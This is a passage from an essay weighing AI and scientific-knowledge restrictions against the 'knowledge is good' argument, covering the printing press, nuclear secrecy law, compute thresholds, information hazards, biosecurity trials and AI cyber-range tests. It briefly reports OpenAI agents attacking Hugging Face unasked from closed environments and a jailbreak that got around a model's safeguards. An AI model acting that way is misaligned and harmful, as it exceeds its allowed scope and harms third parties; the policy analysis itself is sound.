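The Catholic Church used the printing press before it tried to control it. In the 1450s printers were already using Gutenberg's technique to produce indulgences, certificates the Church issued to reduce the punishment for sins. In 1515 Pope Leo X ordered printers to get a church official's approval before printing any book, and in 1559 Rome issued a list of forbidden books. In 1616 it suspended Copernicus's book about the movement of the Earth until censors corrected it.

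So the Church mainly tried to control which ideas people printed, and its rules belong in the top row of the table. A law that let officials decide what AI models may say about religion or politics would be very similar. A rule about who may run one model, which leaves every book and paper in circulation, is much less like the Church's censorship.

### A press cannot write books or act on them

The comparison is less useful to LeCun because he thinks language models mostly spread existing knowledge. He makes exceptions for coding and mathematics, but he told the UN audience that even there the models invent new things only "a little bit".

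If he is right, most of the knowledge in a new frontier model is also in older models, open models and libraries. People would have lost little knowledge when Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, because its other models remained available. They would mainly have lost some extra ability in programming and mathematics. The government was also worried about an ability, the models' skill in finding and exploiting software flaws.

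The proof of VP ≠ VNP suggests that LeCun underestimates how much AI can create, so the loss from restricting it may be larger than his account implies. But the more new knowledge a model can produce by itself, the less it resembles a printing press, which only copies what people have written.

A book also can't act. A printed guide to breaking into computers has no effect until a reader studies it, picks a target and carries out the attack, and the reader may lose interest or get caught first. An agent with the same knowledge can carry out the attack itself, and its owner can run thousands of copies. An agent can also attack without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face. Most countries let anyone buy a chemistry textbook but require a permit to run a chemical plant, and a frontier system has some features of both.

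LeCun's comparison works best for a model that people use only as a tutor. A student who asks it about photosynthesis uses it much like an encyclopedia. But an attacker can use the same weights as the student, so a rule aimed at the attacker can easily cut off the student's access too.

### Regulating what people do with AI

LeCun accepts some limits. Kitson reports that he said at VivaTech, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." Most supporters of limits could agree with that, but they disagree with him about which rules block the spread of knowledge.

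Andrew Ng (2023) argues in *Keep Open Source Free!* that governments should regulate applications of AI and not the technology. He uses "technology" to mean something like a trained general-purpose model, and "application" to mean a product that uses the model, such as a medical device or a chat service. He says LeCun makes the same distinction. Ng also compares AI to electricity, whose good uses far outnumber the bad ones.

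Ng's rule has a practical advantage. A regulator can test whether a medical device gives patients wrong advice, but one who had to approve the underlying model would need to foresee everything anyone might do with it. The rule also leaves research free by default.

However, it doesn't cover harm that happens before there is an application. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to stay inside OpenAI's closed environments and were not part of a product that a regulator could have inspected. A thief who copies a model's weights won't submit a product for approval either. A data centre that runs thousands of AI agents is more like a power station than like a kettle or the physics of electricity. Governments regulate power stations as well as lamps and kettles, because an accident at a power station can hurt people who never bought either. These rules don't restrict scientific knowledge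 of electricity.

### Secret science

The strictest American limits on scientific knowledge concern nuclear weapons, and scientists were the first to impose them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists tested graphite too, got the wrong result, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

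In 1946 Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory by passing the Atomic Energy Act. The act restricts all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the fissionable material they need, and using that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the law restricts it from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private researcher who has never seen a government document.

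In 1979 the government used the act to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin accepted that Morland had probably not written a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and get the bomb sooner.

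The judge then forbade the magazine to print the technical parts because he thought wrongly allowing the article would be worse than wrongly stopping it. A wrongful ban would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but people can repeal bad laws and correct judges' errors. Nobody could correct a nuclear war, which the article might help to cause. He called this difference a "disparity of risk."

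The ban lasted only a few months. The government dropped the case after other publications printed the secret, and the article appeared that November (First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*). No higher court decided whether the judge was right. The episode suggests that an idea is very hard to keep secret once outsiders can work it out. Controls on bomb material and factories don't depend on keeping every idea secret, which is one reason to prefer limits on AI hardware to limits on AI papers. But Mark and Scher warn that the physical barriers to building AI are much lower than those to building a bomb.

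### Open research and computer code

American policy has usually protected open science. The Reagan administration set out the rule for federally funded work in a directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines "fundamental research" as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, these results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that thinks national security requires secrecy must classify the work, and should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant.

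The policy dates from a time when the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology. It drew on a study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, which found that open university research had contributed little to that transfer.

The directive excludes research that companies ordinarily keep secret. It would protect a federally funded university paper about a better way to train neural networks, but not the unpublished method a company uses to train its newest model. Restricting that method could still slow progress, but it wouldn't remove anything from the scientific literature.

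Software is harder to classify because people can read a program and computers can run it. As a student, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish the program, the academic paper, and instructions in plain English. Two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine, but the court rejected the idea that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" removes all constitutional protection.

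The judges also objected that licensing officials had almost unlimited discretion, that an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and that the applicant couldn't appeal to a court. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records that the court later withdrew the opinion. It therefore doesn't bind other courts, though lawyers still study its reasoning.

Mark and Scher apply this reasoning to AI. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, because people don't read billions of numbers to learn what someone else thinks. Although both want governments to be able to restrict dangerous AI, they think a law that classified AI papers would face a very demanding test. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They think a licence for releasing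 models would have a better chance if it had clear standards, quick decisions and court review, and required the government to justify each refusal.

If they are right, the American constitution already makes rules in the top row of the table the hardest to impose. An AI law could still restrict science, but scientists would have a strong case against it.

### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says this was the first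 time the government had used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

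It was also unclear whether the law allowed the order. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But Fable 5's users only send it questions and get answers, and never see the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this a release of technology would be a considerable stretch. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department often sends such private letters about exports of chip-making equipment to particular customers, but had never sent one this broad.

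Two weeks later the government let selected companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). It had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

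In the table's terms, the order restricted access. It didn't withdraw a scientific paper or forbid a training method, but it took a model away from hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had no interest in hacking. Rozenshtein points out that it could also have kept some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the problem that worried the government.

I think LeCun was right to object to an order this broad, but the episode is better evidence against secret orders without clear standards than against all limits on frontier systems. Anthropic also objected, warning that the same standard would stop nearly all new models across the industry. It still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

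### How laws define a frontier model

Legislators have tried to write clearer rules, often by setting a compute threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later training that changes the model. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", but officials can add models trained with less compute to this category, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong there.

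The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, made a much stricter proposal in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains its draft treaty.

| Rule | Operations used in training | What follows |
|---|---|---|
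| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Similar duties, mainly for the largest developers |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Duties to test the model, reduce risks and report incidents |
| Draft treaty | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training |
| Draft treaty | More than 10²⁴ | Nobody may train the model |

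The treaty would prohibit training the 100-billion-number network described earlier, which takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, even though that network would cross none of the three legal thresholds. The treaty would also prohibit new training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. By contrast, the three laws don't cap training or restrict scientific papers. They mainly show that a law can define frontier systems without covering every scientist who uses a neural network.

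Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. The US government's voluntary testing framework is based on ability instead, and covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", according to the Center for American Progress. That threshold rises automatically as models improve, but a developer can't be sure whether a model qualifies until someone has tested it.

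### Better algorithms move the line

A fixed compute threshold gradually stops fitting the systems it was meant to cover. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If a model needs N operations today, an equally capable one will need N / 3ᵗ after t years. For a model at the Californian threshold, this gives:

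| Years from now | Operations needed | Where this falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | At the threshold in California and New York |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Below the EU threshold |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | Below the draft treaty's prohibition |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | Below the level at which the treaty requires monitoring |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last ten years. It is an average, and progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. AI that helps design better algorithms could also speed up the trend.

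Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would then reach university laboratories and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues don't want inspectors in people's homes and doubt such monitoring would be possible. Their treaty would therefore also restrict some research. It would stop work on more capable general AI, and inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods. It would still allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They expect the restrictions to affect thousands or tens of thousands of specialists and to have little effect outside AI.

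They also admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". The optimists' suspicion is most justified here, because a treaty of this kind would restrict published ideas and training methods, the top two rows of the table. Its supporters can't honestly say that it limits only machines, and at most they can claim that it limits a small part of science for an exceptional reason.

Whether such restrictions are needed depends on how long a limit has to last. With a threefold yearly improvement, the operations needed would fall by about 24 percent during a 90-day wait, which a threshold can easily allow for, but by a factor of 59,049 over ten years. So a halt lasting decades would probably have to restrict research, but a short delay would not.

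### Copies, imitations and ordinary chips

Nobody can take back published weights, so they largely escape later limits on access. Even the Biden administration's rule on exporting weights, which the Trump administration rescinded, exempted those that a developer had made public (CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*). A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation therefore has to act before release, possibly before it has clear evidence of harm. LeCun is thus right to expect strict limits to conflict with open models.

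Another difficulty is that his own plan for open AI, Project Tapestry, would make it harder for inspectors to add up the operations used in training. Participants around the world would train a shared model on their own computers and exchange the adjusted numbers instead of their data. This could help a small country take part without giving up its records, but it would also spread the training over many places instead of one data centre.

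Keeping weights secret doesn't prevent imitation either. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying some of its models' abilities this way. Distillation blurs the distinction between access and weights, since someone with enough access to a model can reproduce some of its abilities without its weights. The imitation may also need far less computing than the original, so it can fall below a computing threshold that the original exceeded. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 tried to address this by covering models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million.

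A Harvard Law Review piece questions whether the risk of distillation makes all access an export. The export rules don't treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. If they did, almost any useful software would count as a secret that its users might extract.

A different objection to limits on computing power is that AI chips are harder to police than uranium. Uranium is used mainly for bombs and electricity, and a government can track it without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips can do many kinds of calculation, from weather forecasts to drug research, and nobody has shown how to detect only the dangerous calculations while protecting everyone else's privacy. Strict control of the chips could also give the people in charge a great deal of power.

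The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would limit the intrusion by requiring monitoring only for groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so few households would be affected.

Better algorithms could make that exemption unsafe. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need almost 200 years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations. But if algorithms improved threefold a year for ten years, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 30 hours. The inspectors would then have to monitor much smaller groups of chips, including many that people use for ordinary work.

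## Sorting knowledge that helps from knowledge that harms

The dual-use rebuttal to the optimist argument is that a rule restricting some science can still be worth having if the knowledge it holds back would do more harm than good. More knowledge isn't always better if even one piece of it is harmful on balance once many people have it.

Most optimists need to claim only that knowledge does more good than harm on the whole, so the objection that some knowledge is harmful matters most if somebody can recognise that knowledge in advance. If nobody can, restricting knowledge is guesswork, and knowledge's good record so far is a reason not to restrict it.

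### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave this debate much of its vocabulary. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". People already accept many exceptions to the rule that knowledge is good. Judges keep some evidence from jurors, for example, and researchers don't tell patients in a drug trial who received the placebo.

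Bostrom classifies hazards partly by how the information travels. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard is a general idea, such as the fact that a fission bomb is possible, from which a capable team may be able to work out the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. There are many ways to do harm, so experts who announce which one worries them most can save an attacker a long search.

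Bostrom also classifies hazards by the kind of harm, and one kind, the enemy hazard, is relevant to arms races. Suppose weapons come in generations, and a country can keep only its newest generation secret. If it invents new generations faster, its lead stays the same, but both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. He concludes that a country far ahead can sometimes be safer if it slows down.

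Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is so broad that it covers a bus timetable, which a burglar could use to work out when a house will be empty. The label alone therefore doesn't justify suppressing information. Bostrom would agree, because he set out only to list the possible harms, not to weigh them against the benefits. He also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires. *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright that Bostrom calls "rather dull", became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

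### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

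Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. He imagines that anyone could instead have made one from common household materials. Szilard's campaign for secrecy would then have been hopeless, because he could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If governments had closed physics departments, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out.

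Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless present conditions change. States currently can't reliably stop individuals before they act, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, now about 1.2 billion, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

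Optimists can point out that people have made many inventions without drawing a black ball. If each major invention had a 1 percent chance of being one, a run of 100 without a black ball would still have about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If each had a 10 percent chance, the odds of such a run would be about 1 in 38,000. The record is therefore strong evidence against a large share of black balls but only weak evidence against a small one. It is also weaker evidence about inventions that are very different from earlier ones.

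Another objection is that inventions, unlike balls in an urn, affect one another. A new vaccine can make an old disease much less dangerous. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close when protection becomes affordable, which fits Deutsch's principle of optimism.

The most controversial part is Bostrom's remedy for technologies that let small groups kill millions. He thinks a general defence against them would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* accepts that such technologies may exist but rejects this remedy. A good reason to reject it is that a government able to watch everyone could itself become a terrible danger, since states, rather than lone killers, built the world's nuclear arsenals.

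Bostrom also suggests milder measures, such as running background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else. These don't require watching everybody, but they protect only against dangers that somebody has already identified.

### Four questions for sorting knowledge

Four questions help to identify such dangers:

1. How many people could use the knowledge to cause harm?
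2. How much harm could each of them do?
3. Does a defence exist?
4. Will the defence be in place in time?

Together, the answers give a rough estimate of the expected number of deaths before the defence arrives: n × q × H × T, where n is the number of people with the ability, q is each person's chance per year of using it to cause a disaster, H is the number of deaths per disaster, and T is the number of years until then.

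For example, if n is 1,000 specialists, q is one in a million, H is one million deaths and T is five years, the expected number of deaths is 5,000. If a new tool gives 100,000 people the same ability, the expected number rises to 500,000, even though the knowledge hasn't changed. Someone deciding whether to restrict the knowledge would compare these deaths with the lives it could save.

Nobody can measure q well, so the result is never precise, but the formula still helps show what people disagree about. For example, two people may disagree only about whether a vaccine will take months or ten years. Accidents also count, and for those n is the number of people who work with the dangerous material rather than the number who have read about it.

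### The bird flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted papers about the bird flu virus H5N1. The virus rarely spread between people, but about 60 percent of those with confirmed infections had died. Both teams had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The next month, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting about a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The journals had published both in full by the end of June.

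The best argument for publishing the papers was that few people had the skills and equipment to use them. But a single escape could have started a pandemic, and a vaccine might have come too late. In the 2009 flu pandemic, most of the US vaccine supply arrived after the autumn wave peaked.

Supporters of publication said the papers would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Officials had also found no practical way to give the details only to people who needed them. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied that monitoring of wild viruses was too patchy, and the effects of mutations too hard to predict, for such experiments to save many lives. Nobody is known to have misused the papers since. This counts against the most pessimistic predictions, but it would also be likely if the yearly risk of misuse were one in a thousand.

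The voluntary pause stopped one kind of experiment for about a year, while most flu research continued. A broader pause in US funding, from October 2014 to December 2017, was less well targeted. At first it also stopped some work on MERS, a respiratory disease, including the development of animals for testing treatments. Officials soon exempted several of these projects.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed parts. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would reverse them all.

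In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala and colleagues) that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect it either. It could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror cells. The group recommended that funders not support such work unless strong evidence showed that mirror life would be safe.

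The authors thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so nobody could yet misuse them. But the possible harm was among the largest described in biology, and defences looked inadequate. Doctors might treat some patients with mirror-image antibiotics, but nobody could treat all the world's forests and farmland.

Stopping so early also gives up little. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, without making a living mirror cell, and the authors wanted that research to continue. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image proteins at Westlake University in China, worried in a 2025 *Nature* article that restrictions might go too far and obstruct this work. His concern is about which research to restrict, and that is much easier to settle now than after a company has built a business on mirror cells.

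The warning, which came with a technical report of about 300 pages, was an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense because it told the world about a possible danger. But scientists were already moving towards mirror cells, and they couldn't decide to stop without knowing why they should. In this case, more knowledge about a danger helped people avoid creating it, which supports the optimists' argument.

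### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

Laboratory biology takes skill, which has limited how many people could misuse it. AI could remove some of that protection, and researchers have run controlled trials to test whether it does.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes a small trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Scores averaged 25 percent for people with only the internet and 63 percent for people who also had Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would be dangerous without them.

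However, a written plan doesn't show that someone can do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a much larger trial, in which 153 beginners worked in a laboratory over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The participants attempted five tasks, such as growing cells, which together resembled the work needed to produce a virus.

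Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, so AI had no significant effect on the main measure. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells, 53 against 42, but chance could explain this difference too. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 times (a large benefit). Because so few people completed the core tasks, the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

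*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that, on problems solved at a computer, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models working alone often did better than the beginners who used them.

Together, the trials suggest that in 2025 AI helped beginners much more with answering questions than with the practical work. The laboratory trial gives some support to LeCun's view that people exaggerate the biological danger. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and the best models of December 2026 are far more capable, so it can't show that the newer models are safe.

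Developers may be able to keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model. In October 2026 researchers tried to separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge in open-weight models that work with proteins, by removing selected data before training. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the filtering was effective and selective, but determined users might be able to undo it by training the model further.

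### AI that breaks into networks

The evidence on computer security is more worrying. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

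By December the institute had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in during every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newest model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

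The models had advantages that a real attacker might lack. The institute had switched off their safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Results were more mixed on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

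The number of people who can use such skills depends on who has the models. OpenAI can put safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models matched the security skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so if the smaller gap persists, open models will match its security skills between about March and June 2027. The institute cautions that open models may take longer to repeat the most recent jumps.

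Many defences against these attacks already exist, such as fixing known flaws and requiring a second proof of identity at login. The difficulty is getting everyone to use them in time.

### The factoring records

In codebreaking, defenders have had plenty of warning. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on factoring being much harder than multiplying. Anyone can multiply 101 by 103 to get 10,403, but finding those two numbers from 10,403 takes longer. Real RSA keys contain numbers hundreds of digits long, and someone who can factor the number in a key can read messages meant for its owner.

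Researchers track how secure the method is by trying to factor published challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits (binary digits) since 2020. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu announced that he had factored an 862-bit number, according to *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026). Weis says he factored an 896-bit number with Claude on September 19 (*RSA-896*, 2026). He used idle graphics chips, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

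These records came from faster engineering rather than a new mathematical weakness in RSA. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number, the usual size today, would be about 35 billion times as hard as factoring the 896-bit record. The older 1,024-bit keys are less safe. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack them, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

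The owner of a 1,024-bit key can protect themselves by switching to a longer one. Publishing the records probably does more good than harm, because it gives owners a reason to switch and gives thieves little they can use against modern keys. The people at risk are those who depend on old equipment that nobody will update.

### When the same knowledge builds the defence

Optimists answer the dual-use rebuttal by arguing that defenders need dangerous knowledge too. A company can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, and a laboratory can't make a vaccine against a virus it isn't allowed to study. Secrecy may therefore protect attackers who discover the same knowledge independently.

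In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe found that this argument works better in some fields than in others. A software maker who learns of a flaw can often fix it easily and send the fix to millions of computers. Nobody can fix a biological weakness in millions of people that way. So researchers used to openness in computer security shouldn't assume it is equally safe in biology.

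Even in software, better tools for finding flaws may help attackers before they help defenders, a pattern Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a fraction f of them. Defenders fix the flaws they find, so attackers can use only those that defenders missed, which number 100 × f × (1 − f).

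| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws that attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better AI makes this program more dangerous until each side can find half of the flaws, and safer after that. So the optimists could be right about the long run, and the next few years could still be dangerous. The example also assumes that defenders fix flaws immediately, which they often don't.

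The evidence from Britain fits such a transition. Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that Linux developers had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. At that point experts had not seen a matching increase in attacks.

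Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar mistakes more quickly and cheaply, partly with open models, and none of the attacks used a new kind of weakness.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI currently favours attackers because they can use it more freely (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses very little if an AI agent crashes a stolen computer, but a hospital that lets an agent repair its network has to worry that the agent will shut down the machines that keep patients alive. Cleverer models won't remove this difference unless they are also more reliable.

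### What scientists foresaw at Asilomar

Optimists also argue that nobody can predict which knowledge will be dangerous. Nuclear physics provides evidence for and against this. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". But after reading about the speech, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction and foresaw both power stations and bombs.

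A better test is the response to recombinant DNA, made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do.

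They ended the moratorium for most experiments and replaced it with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. For some experiments, scientists had to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed that a few experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being. The US government turned these recommendations into official guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later as evidence of safety accumulated.

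The scientists had overestimated the danger. In *Asilomar 1975* (2008), Berg wrote that researchers had since done countless experiments with recombinant DNA without any known harm to public health. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided the alarm had been a mistake.

The organisers also deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a huge secret programme to develop them, which later used genetic engineering. So the participants worried too much about accidents and did not discuss the real danger of deliberate misuse, which supports the optimists' doubts about sorting knowledge in advance.

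But the mistake did little harm. The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, though the later rules caused further delays. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to produce human insulin in bacteria had to travel to a military laboratory in England because American rules required such strict containment. Scientists at Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre succeeded that year using synthetic genes, which were exempt from the strictest rules. The resulting drug reached American patients in 1982.

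Even if all the precautions had delayed the drug by a year, most diabetics could still have used insulin from pigs and cattle. A similar delay to the only treatment for a deadly disease would have been much worse. Asilomar therefore supports precautions that are temporary, narrow and easy to relax, but not confidence in anyone's first guess about where the danger lies.

### Choosing the order of inventions

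People who accept most of the optimists' case can still want some inventions to come before others. Bostrom called this idea differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002) and argued for trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers.

For example, suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in five years and the defence against it in eight, leaving people exposed for three years. If all research slowed to half speed, they would arrive in ten and sixteen years, and the exposure would double to six years. If all research went twice as fast, the exposure would fall to a year and a half. But delaying only the dangerous technology by three years, or developing only the defence three years sooner, would eliminate the exposure.

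This is a good argument against slowing science in general but a weaker one for speeding everything up, because some parts of a defence can't go faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade without making people or institutions think ten times as fast. They compare this to living through the century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. After Pfizer and BioNTech had the results of their final COVID vaccine trial, for example, American regulators took almost a month to hold a key meeting about the vaccine, a wait that faster research would not have shortened.

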